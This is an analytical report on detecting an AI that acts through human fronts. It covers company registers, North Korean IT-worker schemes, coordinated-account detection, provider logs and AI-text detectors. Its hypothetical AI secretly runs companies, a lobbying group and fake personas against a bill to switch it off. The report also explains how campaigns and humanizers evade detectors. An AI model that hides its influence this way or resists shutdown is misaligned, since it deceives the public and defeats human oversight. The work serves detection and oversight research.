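Suppose each director in the running example holds all the shares in a company and registers as its sole controller. Directors who believe they work for a wealthy investor would think they were filing a false entry. But if there is no investor and only an AI gives the orders, the entry may be correct, since no other individual controls the company. Messages in which a director discussed keeping "the investor" off the form would be useful evidence of concealment, but they would lead investigators to look for a person who doesn't exist.

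The original American law would also have missed some of the organisations that matter most. It exempted companies with more than 20 full-time employees, an office in the US and more than $5 million a year in receipts, because the government thought them less likely to launder money. It also exempted most tax-exempt organisations. An American version of the server company could have become exempt as it grew, and the lobbying group might never have had to register. The group would probably have to name its officers and directors in an annual tax return, but they would be the same humans.

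### North Korea's remote workers

The closest human precedent for an AI behind human fronts is a North Korean scheme to earn foreign currency. During the pandemic, when its workers could not travel, the country began placing thousands of IT specialists in remote jobs at foreign companies. They worked mostly from China, Russia and Southeast Asia under false, stolen or borrowed identities. To American employers, they appeared to be competent programmers with American names and addresses, but their pay went to the North Korean state.

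American courts have sentenced several of the local helpers. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) and the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026) cover two of the larger cases. The dates for the Arizona case come from court documents, as reported in an article quoted in Schneier's *First Sentencing in Scheme to Help North Koreans Infiltrate US Companies*.

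| | Christina Chapman, Arizona | Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| US companies deceived | 309 | More than 100 |
| Period | October 2020 to October 2023 | About 2021 to October 2024 |
| Stolen identities | 68 | At least 80 |
| Proceeds | More than $17 million | More than $5 million |
| Prison sentences | 102 months | 108 and 92 months |

Both schemes depended on people in the US to handle physical tasks. Employers posted laptops to addresses they believed were their new programmers' homes. Chapman received the laptops, installed software, and kept them running in her house so that the work appeared to come from the US. She also helped check the stolen identities and received the workers' wages in her own bank accounts. Fortune (2025) reports that she had so much work that she hired two assistants. Kejia Wang managed at least five other helpers, who together kept hundreds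 of computers in their homes. The two Wangs also set up companies, including Hopana Tech and Independent Lab, which had no staff and did no business but made the workers look like employees of real American firms. Millions of dollars from the deceived employers passed through the companies' accounts.

A register of beneficial owners might not have helped much with those companies. New Jersey residents set them up, and a form could have accurately named those residents as owners without revealing anything about North Korea.

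The official announcements describe the searches and seizures but not what first exposed the schemes. Fox News reports that investigators in the Chapman case noticed dozens of remote employees with the same Arizona address, and company systems in use from unexpected countries. This is plausible, but the article is weak evidence because it also puts her takings at $800,000 or more, far above the amounts the court ordered her to pay. If the article is right about the address, hardly any employer could have spotted the pattern alone, since each of the 309 companies knew only its own programmer's address. Chapman's banks were better placed to notice, because wages earned under many names were arriving in her accounts. The IRS announcement doesn't mention whether any bank reported this.

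Cases at individual employers are better documented. KnowBe4, a company that trains staff in computer security, interviewed one applicant four times by video, ran a background check and compared his face with his photograph. He passed, using a stolen American identity and a stock photograph altered with AI. Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024) reports that the company found him only after he had started work, when its security team noticed suspicious activity. At Amazon, a delay of 110 milliseconds suggested that a systems administrator supposedly in the US was typing from much further away. Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, says in eSecurity Planet's *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues* that the company would not have found the worker if it hadn't been looking for North Koreans.

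The precedent supports both sides of the dispute over visible traces. The schemes left laptops, payroll records and bank transfers. Investigators who searched Chapman's house found more than 90 laptops, and she had labelled each one with the employer's name and the stolen identity that went with it. Yet the farm had been running for three years by then, and the employers it deceived included Fortune 500 companies. Because these schemes were all discovered, they can't show how many others went unnoticed or for how long.

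The clues at Amazon and, apparently, in Arizona arose because the workers were not where they claimed to be, and KnowBe4's employee was not who he claimed to be. The AI's directors in the example would not give investigators these clues, because they use their own names and live at their own addresses. They are more like Chapman than like the programmers, and human helpers were the part of the North Korean operation that American police could reach. Eight other defendants in the Wang case were still at large when the court sentenced the two men. A director can likewise give investigators messages, account numbers and testimony, but investigators first need a reason to question the director.

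### What AI already does for sanctions evaders

Some of the North Korean workers now use AI. Arnold, who once served on the UN panel that monitored sanctions against North Korea, distinguishes "AI-assisted" evasion, in which AI helps with particular tasks, from "AI-enabled" evasion, in which it runs a whole scheme. Nearly all the observed cases are AI-assisted. North Korean applicants have used generative AI to produce online personas, covering letters and CVs, and have used live deepfakes to disguise themselves in interviews. Financial institutions reported more suspected deepfakes to FinCEN in 2023 and 2024. In an ordinary fraud in early 2024, criminals used a fake video call to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to send them nearly $27 million.

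Arnold's account of AI-run company networks is a forecast. In it, AI invents directors and addresses for hundreds of shell companies, files their paperwork, makes small payments between them so that they look active, and leaves them dormant until a new sanction makes them useful. Agents might also test a bank's screening with a series of slightly different payments to find out what triggers an alert. The paper's summary says that states seeking banned weapons are already "beginning" to probe screening systems in this way, but the body of the paper argues only that such tools could feasibly help them. Arnold also quotes FATF's June 2025 judgement that the evidence on AI was "too nascent to draw conclusions".

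Even the forecast does not describe AI direction. The agents that Arnold imagines would choose the route for the money, but human operators would set their objectives, such as moving a sum from a sanctioned company to an offshore account with the least risk of detection.

If the forecast is right, one of the better ways of finding fronts would nonetheless become less effective. Shell companies need a lot of paperwork, and people make mistakes in it. UN investigators once used several errors in the registration of a ship, the *Koti*, to connect it to evasion networks they hadn't known about. An AI that filled in every form correctly and never gave two companies the same address would leave no such clues.

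Arnold suggests replacing them with checks aimed at automation. One, a "circuit breaker", would freeze a chain of software-initiated transfers for human review if it moved too fast, say through ten jurisdictions in ten seconds. That might well stop a launderer who moves money quickly, but the lobbying group's rent would still go through because it is a monthly payment that crosses no border.

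## Can platforms detect coordinated accounts run by language models?

The lobbying group in the example needs public support and could fake some of it on social media. Suppose the AI also runs 40 accounts that pose as local residents. They complain about electricity prices, welcome a new data centre and criticise the switch-off bill. Each has its own name, photograph and opinions on unrelated topics such as football.

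Platforms use the term *coordinated inauthentic behaviour* for accounts that work together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. Trade unionists who all post the same slogan on the morning of a strike are coordinated but not inauthentic. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) note that coordination is easier to measure than inauthenticity, and they could not tell from their data on a British election whether the accounts were authentic. A platform's staff can see more than outside researchers, including the internet addresses and phone numbers behind an account and who paid for its advertisements.

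### The standard method

In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), Pacheco and colleagues set out the standard method for finding coordinated accounts and tried it on campaigns about US elections, the Hong Kong protests, the Syrian civil war and cryptocurrencies. The method works on almost any trace that accounts leave.

1. List each account's links, hashtags, images or posting times.
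2. Give rare items more weight than common ones.
3. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the pairs whose similarity is too high to be a likely coincidence.
5. Draw a line between the accounts in each remaining pair and read off the groups.

The weights matter a great deal. A common choice is the natural logarithm of the ratio of all accounts to those that posted the item. Among 100,000 accounts, a news story that half of them shared gets a weight of ln 2, about 0.7, while an obscure web page that ten of them shared gets ln 10,000, about 9.2.

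Suppose accounts A, B and C each post three links. All three post the news story, and A and B also post the same obscure page. Each remaining link is to an obscure page that only one account posted. The usual measure of overlap between two accounts is *cosine similarity*, which runs from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for accounts with identical lists. The analyst squares the weight of each item that both accounts posted and adds up the squares, then does the same for each account's full list. The similarity is the first sum divided by the square root of the product of the other two.

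| Pair | Links in common | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | The news story and one obscure page | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| A and C | The news story | 0.33 | 0.003 |

With the weights, the link between A and C practically disappears, which is right, since half the platform posted that story.

### How many matches arise by chance

The fourth step needs a threshold, and on a large platform even very unlikely coincidences happen often. Suppose 100,000 accounts choose at random from 10,000 links, and each account has a 1 in 500 chance of sharing any given link. Each account then shares 20 links on average. Two particular accounts have a 1/500 × 1/500 chance, or 4 in a million, of both sharing a given link, so across all 10,000 links they have 0.04 in common on average.

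The chance that two accounts share exactly *k* links is very nearly e^(−0.04) × 0.04^k / k!, the Poisson formula for rare events. It falls steeply as *k* rises, but 100,000 accounts make about 5 billion pairs.

| Links in common | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 196 million |
| 2 or more | 3.9 million |
| 3 or more | 52,000 |
| 4 or more | 520 |
| 5 or more | 4 |

An analyst who treated three links in common as proof of coordination would wrongly accuse the owners of 52,000 pairs of accounts. Requiring five would reduce that to about four pairs. (If every account posted exactly 20 links, the figures would be about 38,000 and 1.4.) The false pairs would be scattered across the platform, but if the AI's 40 accounts all posted the same five pages, they would form 780 pairs in one tight group, which would essentially never happen by chance.

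But real people don't choose links at random. Suppose 1,000 beekeepers share an average of 20 links each, all from the same 200 pages about bees. Two beekeepers would have two links in common on average, but about 26,000 of the 499,500 pairs would have five or more. The threshold that left four false pairs on the whole platform would therefore falsely flag thousands of pairs of beekeepers. The calculation rules out coincidence but not common interests, so a good study also needs a comparison group. Some of the data that Di Marco and colleagues used include a comparison group of ordinary accounts that used the same hashtags at the same time as a known campaign.

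OpenAI was similarly cautious about linking two suspected Chinese operations. An account in one had posted images that fake accounts in the other had shared earlier. OpenAI did not think this was enough to establish a connection, though it strengthened the impression of one.

Even a sound match between accounts proves only that they are coordinated, not that they are automated or malicious. Forty volunteers with a shared spreadsheet can produce the same pattern as forty automated accounts.

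### When every message is different

Detectors that look for copied text or synchronised posting depend on accounts repeating each other, as they did in older campaigns because writing fresh posts took time. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that language models remove this constraint. Accounts run by a model can have realistic photographs, use the slang of the community they join and post at irregular hours, so these detectors have less to find.

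Simulations support this. An early one, BotSim, created a botnet driven by language models and showed that detectors trained on older data became less accurate at recognising its individual accounts as bots. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested detectors on the harder task of finding a group of accounts.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram. The messages concerned the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. The researchers then added invented campaigns to the data, usually of ten channels each. Every campaign channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that promoted a fictional story. Because the researchers had planted the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should find.

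Each detector's score is the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| What the detector looks for | Score on an easy campaign | Score after a change of tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
| The same link within an hour | 1.00 (posts carry a link) | No better than guessing (no link) |
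| Posts in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 (all post within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (posting spread over six hours) |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 (reworded stories with distinctive names) | 0.74–0.80 (vague rumours) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one vague post a day) |

An operator can defeat the first three detectors with trivial changes. The last detector compares the meaning of posts, using software that measures how similar sentences are in content, whatever their wording or language. It found every campaign that posted four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

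Quiet campaigns were harder to detect. Even with a score of 0.94, someone who reviewed the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel, because some ordinary channels resemble one another even more closely. In the hardest case, a threshold low enough to catch 80 per cent of the campaign channels also flagged 16.6 per cent of the ordinary ones, or roughly 30 ordinary channels for every eight campaign channels. Campaign channels made up about a twentieth of the total in this test. On a real platform they would probably be far rarer, and the ratio would be far worse.

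The rate of false positives also varied by type of channel. That threshold flagged 30 per cent of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 29 per cent of those that compile open-source intelligence, but 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some groups were small (only eight channels were Israeli), so the exact rates are uncertain. The rates probably differ because channels that relay the same news agencies sound alike. A platform that tuned its detector to catch quiet campaigns could therefore penalise particular political communities.

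Real operations may be easier or harder to catch than these. The campaign channels were only two weeks old, while real operators often use older accounts. On the other hand, none of the campaigns adapted to the detectors.

### When ordinary users also write with AI

Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulated Telegram, where language models also wrote the posts of 100 ordinary channels. Every detector failed. The one that compares meaning had scored 1.00 on the same kind of campaign in the real data, but scored only 0.58 and 0.61 in two runs of the simulation. To catch 80 per cent of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the 120 others.

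The campaign channels were harder to spot in this version partly because they posted more cover material, but mainly because the ordinary channels also looked coordinated. All the simulated channels ran on the same model and reacted to the same news, so they kept producing near-identical posts. The detector measured a typical ordinary channel as about 40 times more coordinated than its real counterpart.

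If two strangers ask the same model to write about the same electricity bill, their posts may be as alike as those of two accounts with one controller. An investigator could then wrongly link the strangers' accounts. This risk grows as more people write with AI, but the simulation probably exaggerates it because real users choose among several models and give them different instructions.

A detector can also mistake people the campaign has persuaded for members of it. When the simulated ordinary channels followed campaign channels, some began to repeat the campaign's stories in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them as members. In the running example, it might flag a pensioner whom the forty fake residents had convinced.

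### What a campaign cannot easily vary

An AI can easily vary its accounts' wording and working hours, but the accounts must all serve the same purpose. The 40 residents all have to oppose the same bill before the same committee votes, and they will probably reply to the same few legislators and repost the same allies. Investigators can therefore look for common targets, bursts of activity before decisions, accounts that hold similar positions in the network of who follows whom, and agreement on points where real neighbours would differ. Timing can help even when the text shows no sign of coordination. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the gaps between comments to test whether four accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were following one script.

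*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that such similarities persist. The researchers simulated a social network of 50 language-model agents. Ten worked for a campaign to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom shared the campaign's politics. In the first version, the researchers told the ten campaign agents only their goal. In the second, they also told each one who the other nine were. In the third, the ten conferred privately every five rounds to review results and agree on tactics. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 rounds each time.

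| | Goal only | Knew their teammates | Planned together | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten's reposts that went to one another | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of their posts (maximum 1) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they reposted (maximum 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

In the first column, agents that didn't know who their teammates were still behaved far more alike than ordinary users did. A common instruction was enough to produce this similarity, so an investigator who searched for messages between them would find none. Agents that knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as much as agents that planned together.

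The result is encouraging for detection, but it has limits. Some of the gap in similarity may exist because the ordinary agents disagreed with one another about politics. The agents were also trying to spread a hashtag, not to avoid detection. An AI trying to stay hidden could stop its accounts from reposting one another. This would remove the clearest signal in the table, though it might slow the campaign's spread.

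### Swarms in theory and in practice

Schroeder and colleagues call the mature form of this threat a *malicious AI swarm*. They define it as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared objectives while varying what they write, adapt in real time to people's responses, need minimal human oversight and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of personas, test many versions of a message and copy whatever works. If the personas appear in many separate communities, people may mistake them for a majority.

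Swarms whose agents adapt locally and synchronise only occasionally may also leave few orders from a central command to trace. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots movements. They recommend continuous monitoring with public audits, and realistic simulations for testing detectors, but expect these measures to make attacks harder rather than stop them all.

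A sceptic could reply that when the article appeared in January 2026, there was little evidence that anyone had deployed such a swarm. Its examples from elections in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States were deepfakes and invented news outlets, which people can produce one at a time. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the harms they describe are conditional. They also cite Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns but considers their effect on public opinion an open question. Di Marco and colleagues measured how far coordinated accounts spread their messages. They found little influence in the 2019 British election, but some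 state-backed campaigns elsewhere spread their messages as far as accounts at the very centre of their networks would have.

The objection is weaker now that more cases are on record. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers Russia's long-running Doppelganger campaign, its offshoots and nine other operations on Facebook and Instagram. All of these networks used generative AI in some form. The most automated was a commercial operation based in Israel, with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. It connected clusters of fake accounts directly to an AI company's service, which wrote comments suited to each post to boost the operation's main pages.

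This meets part of the definition of a swarm. Meta describes large-scale automation and coordination, but not agents that remember, adapt or choose their own tactics, and it believes the operators were working for several clients. *AI direction* would require much more than Meta describes. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) proposes that researchers treat "swarm" as a matter of degree and ask how an operation divides its labour and decisions, since counting automated accounts won't establish who is in charge. Signs of human strategic control might include human edits to AI-written messages, or a change in who does what after a platform removes some accounts, but outsiders would seldom see either.

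Meta maintains that behavioural detection still works against campaigns that use AI, and some of its cases show why. One Russian network kept Facebook pages dormant for months, then renamed them all at once just before its campaign in Hungary began. Part of a Ukrainian and Bulgarian network posted identical stories from different accounts in quick succession. A careful AI could avoid these mistakes. Meta's cases, like the North Korean schemes, are also only the ones that were discovered.

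In a rare case that outsiders later learned about, University of Zurich researchers used language models to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 without the forum's permission. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Reddit said it had detected many of the fake accounts, but the forum learned their purpose from the researchers, who told the moderators after the experiment ended. The moderators announced it to users in April 2025.

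Detecting the accounts at that stage may be too late to undo their effect. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a debate on abortion among 200 human-like agents and added 80 AI agents that argued against the majority. Opinion soon drifted back when the 80 left after ten rounds, but when they left after 30, it ended up about where it would have been if they had stayed for all 50. The "humans" were language models too, so the experiment is weak evidence about people. But if people behave similarly, a platform might be looking for the cause of a change in opinion after the accounts responsible had stopped posting.

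### What AI companies can see

Many of the public cases came to light because the operators used a commercial AI service whose provider could read their prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) announced a ban on Russian ChatGPT accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a fictitious organization presented as a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI shared its information with Meta, which then found and removed 24 accounts and pages. The institute's videos featured AI-generated analysts, and its index supposedly measured the real independence of states.

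Such records can reveal what public posts don't. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports about a much wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that investigators then searched the open internet and found activity consistent with some of the tactics the user had mentioned. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers another operation whose staff used ChatGPT to polish their work reports and asked it for code to automate logins to several social networks. In both cases, the operators exposed their activities by using ChatGPT for office work as well as propaganda.

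One case from October 2026 is especially close to the running example. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* exposed two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the Russian campaign set up a Social Research Center in Latin America, apparently controlled it through an invented person, and recruited local people to do its research. The evidence suggested that these recruits worked in good faith and did not know who was behind it. They also appeared to have written much of the published material themselves.

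Hardly any of the detectors above would have flagged those employees, because they were real people doing original work. Posts under their own names would probably have fallen outside Meta's policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which concerns false identities. OpenAI could see the operation because the people running it used ChatGPT, including to produce fake leaked documents. The lobbying group's real staff would be just as hard to flag from their posts.

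A provider's records may be incomplete even when they exist. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work, so each company might hold only some of the records. Still, these records could provide the evidence of AI direction that bank statements, company registers and public posts lack. If an AI ran a campaign through a commercial service, the logs might contain its plans and its orders to the 40 accounts, along with any instructions from a human. A log without human instructions would not prove that the AI acted on its own, because a human might have given them elsewhere.

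All this depends on the AI using somebody else's service. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it themselves, and then no AI company sees the conversations. Antonakaki and Ioannidis produced their campaigns with such a model, Qwen2.5-72B. On a single high-end chip, it could simulate an hour of activity by 100 Telegram channels in about a minute, so running 40 fake residents would use little of the chip's capacity. The chip's owner might hold useful records, but in the example the owner could be the server company, which is one of the AI's own fronts.

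## What does detecting AI-written text prove?

Investigators have a campaign's texts even when no AI company holds logs of it. The four organisations in the example produce letters to legislators, press releases, bids for contracts and job advertisements. Software can estimate whether a language model wrote these texts, and the best detectors are now very accurate on long, undisguised passages. But this is of limited help, because many honest organisations also write with AI.

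### Three ways to detect AI text

The oldest approach scores how predictable a text is. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and people tend to choose unlikely words more often than AI does. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. If the four words of a sentence have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. A sentence with probabilities of 0.5, 0.01, 0.25 and 0.05 has a perplexity of about 11.2, so it looks more human. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much it varies across the text. Formal or simple human prose is also predictable, so this approach can mistake it for AI text.

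A second approach trains a classifier on many texts that people have labelled as human or AI. The classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two groups, even if its developers don't know what that is. Pangram and Originality.ai, two other commercial detectors, work this way.

The third approach, watermarking, requires the AI company's cooperation. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method. When several next words would do equally well, a model normally chooses among them at random. A watermarking model chooses using random numbers generated from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it more often than they would by chance.

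In a simplified version of the test, each word of an unmarked text has an even chance of matching the key. An unmarked 200-word letter should then contain about 100 matches, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. If 140 words match, the count is (140 − 100) / 7.07 = 5.66 standard deviations above the expected count. This number is called the *z-score*. The table compares that letter with two harder cases.

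| Passage | Expected matches | Actual matches | z-score | Chance of so many in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200-word letter | 100 | 140 | 5.66 | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| The same letter after heavy editing | 100 | 116 | 2.26 | About 1 in 70 |
| 20-word extract from the original | 10 | 14 | 1.79 | About 1 in 17 |

If only 80 words of the edited letter still carry the mark, its score would be suspicious for a single letter, but someone who screened 100,000 unmarked letters would find about 1,400 that scored at least as high. The actual method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, is more elaborate than this example, but it too works better on longer passages. It can put little of the mark in computer code or in sentences where only one choice of word is correct.

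### How often the detectors are wrong

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors that work without a key. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including novels, news and reviews, and had four AI models write matching ones. They also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to evade detection. The table gives false positive rates and false negative rates, the shares of AI passages that a detector missed. The ranges cover the four models.

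| Passages | GPTZero: human flagged | GPTZero: AI missed | Pangram: human flagged | Pangram: AI missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel extracts, about 970 words | 0.5% | 0–3.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Product reviews, about 80 words | 2.4% | 0.5–5.0% | 0.5% | 0–0.5% |
| Product reviews under 50 words | 3.0% | 1.5–13.4% | 1.9% | 0–1.5% |
| Novel extracts after StealthGPT | – | 44–77% | – | 0% |
| Product reviews after StealthGPT | – | 64–68% | – | 2.5–5.0% |

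These results slightly understate the detectors' error rates, because Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they tested it on. But in June 2026 Epoch AI found similarly low error rates using the detectors' default settings. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 495 human passages of about 500 words, while Originality.ai flagged 4 per cent. All three missed 1 per cent or less of the AI passages written from a basic prompt. However, a detector that flags none of 495 human passages could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, which would mean about 6,000 false alarms in a million human letters.

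Epoch AI also prompted newer models with five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors then missed 10 to 18 per cent of the resulting passages, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. This method required no special software.

Pangram's success against StealthGPT did not carry over to another humanizer. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had an AI model rewrite 642 academic abstracts, then ran the results through the humanizer Undetectable AI. Pangram and GPTZero each missed 96 to 99 per cent of them. The two studies used different texts, humanizers and versions of Pangram, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the difference in results. Still, a detector's record against one humanizer is a poor guide to its performance against another.

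Humanizers can also introduce factual errors. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) points out that a rewrite can keep almost all of a text's meaning and still make it false by changing a number or dropping a name. In one example that Jabarian and Imas print, StealthGPT rewrote a passage about a North Dakota bill and added a witness called Whitney Mangus, who does not appear in that passage. A lobbyist who sent a legislator a letter with such an error might have to account for it.

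Detectors can also flag text that a human drafted and an AI then improved. Karr and colleagues asked an AI to improve the prose of abstracts, most of them presumably written by people. Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the improved abstracts from 2013–15 and 80 per cent of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 per cent. The prompt allowed more than grammar corrections, but *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found the same problem with edits it classed as extremely minor. After one older model had made such edits, Pangram flagged 43 per cent of the texts and GPTZero 65 per cent. A flag may therefore correctly indicate that an AI changed the wording, but it does not show that an AI wrote the text.

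Short texts need their own thresholds, as *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) argues. Suppose a detector averages a score over every word, and the words' scores are independent and follow a bell curve. If its threshold flags 1 per cent of 200-word human passages, that threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. The average score of 20-word passages varies √10, or 3.16, times as much, so the same threshold is only 0.74 standard deviations above the average and flags 23 per cent of human passages. The paper proposes that detectors return "not enough text" when they would catch too few AI passages of that length. That would often be the right result for the 40 fake residents, who mostly write a sentence or two at a time.

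Error rates also depend on who is writing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran several detectors on academic texts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT. Some detectors flagged less than 1 per cent of the writing and others flagged nearly all of it. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one freely available detector flagged 81 per cent of human passages in Kazakh and tended to rate human passages as more AI-like than AI ones. An investigator would have to test a detector on the relevant language and type of document before relying on it.

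Outside an experiment, false negatives are nearly impossible to count. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed and found very few false positives. But it could not estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because nobody knew which applicants had used AI. Investigators of fronts would have the same problem.

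Older benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. Jabarian and Imas included an open-source detector trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and it flagged between 31 and 78 per cent of human passages as AI-written, depending on the genre. Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) put Originality.ai's false positive rate at 9 per cent and GPTZero's false negative rate at 10 per cent, but Pangram competes with both companies, so these figures deserve some caution.

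### Is there a limit to detection?

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that detection must become harder as AI writing comes to resemble human writing. Their proof uses the *total variation distance* (TV) between the two, which is the largest gap, across all possible categories of text, between the share of AI texts and the share of human texts in a category. TV is 0 when the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 when they never overlap.

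The texts that a detector flags are one such category. The share of AI texts it catches can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and the detector flags 1 per cent of human texts, it can catch at most 21 per cent of AI texts. Averaging this ceiling over every possible false positive rate gives a limit on the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the score from the Telegram tests, applied here to AI and human texts:

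AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and guessing would score 0.5.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish how large TV is. The same formula can be used to calculate a minimum TV from a detector's AUC. Pangram's lowest AUC for any genre and model in Jabarian and Imas's main test was 0.9979, which is possible only if TV was above 0.93. Plainly prompted AI text was therefore very different from human text in 2025. Epoch AI's imitation test suggests that a better prompt can reduce that difference.

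Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a small difference between AI and human text is enough if the detector has many samples from the same source. Suppose a phrase appears in 60 per cent of AI letters and 40 per cent of human letters. Judging one letter by that phrase alone gives the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. If an investigator has 25 letters from one writer and goes by whether most contain the phrase, the error rate falls to about 15 per cent, and with 101 letters it is about 2 per cent. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of letters needed, but an investigator with enough letters can detect any difference that remains.

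This helps with the lobbying group, which may well have published a hundred letters under its own name. It helps less with the 40 residents, because before pooling their posts an investigator would have to show that they came from one source, which is what the investigator is trying to find out. The reply also depends on the samples being independent and the source staying the same, so the result would be weaker if an AI and a human secretary took turns writing the letters.

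### Measuring a whole collection

A related method estimates how much of a collection is AI text without judging any single document. Suppose a word appears in 1 per cent of human sentences and 5 per cent of AI sentences. If it appears in 2 per cent of a collection's sentences, about a quarter of the collection's sentences came from AI, because 2 is a quarter of the way from 1 to 5. In practice, researchers use many words and find the share of AI text that best fits all their frequencies.

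*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) used this method to estimate that language models had written or substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences. A 2025 follow-up, *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, put the share at up to 24 per cent of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024, and about 18 per cent in consumers' complaints about financial companies. Those figures are two years old, and the shares are probably higher now.

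The method assumes that human writing has changed little, so it will overestimate the AI share if people pick up words that a model uses often. The estimate could still help the committee considering the switch-off bill. If AI wrote about 30 per cent of the text in the committee's ordinary mail but 90 per cent in letters against the bill, somebody has probably organised the letters or given people a tool to write them. The estimate wouldn't show which letters came from real residents.

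### What the law requires AI companies to mark

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in machine-readable form and to offer a means of detection. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and a grace period for older ones ended on 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A company in breach can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover (Garina, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, 2026).

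One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed (European Commission, 2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* reports that text watermarks now cover its current models worldwide and several older ones, though some of the older ones may not mark text reliably if a customer changes certain settings. Regulators, police, journalists and independent researchers can apply to use the watermark detector, but the general public can't yet.

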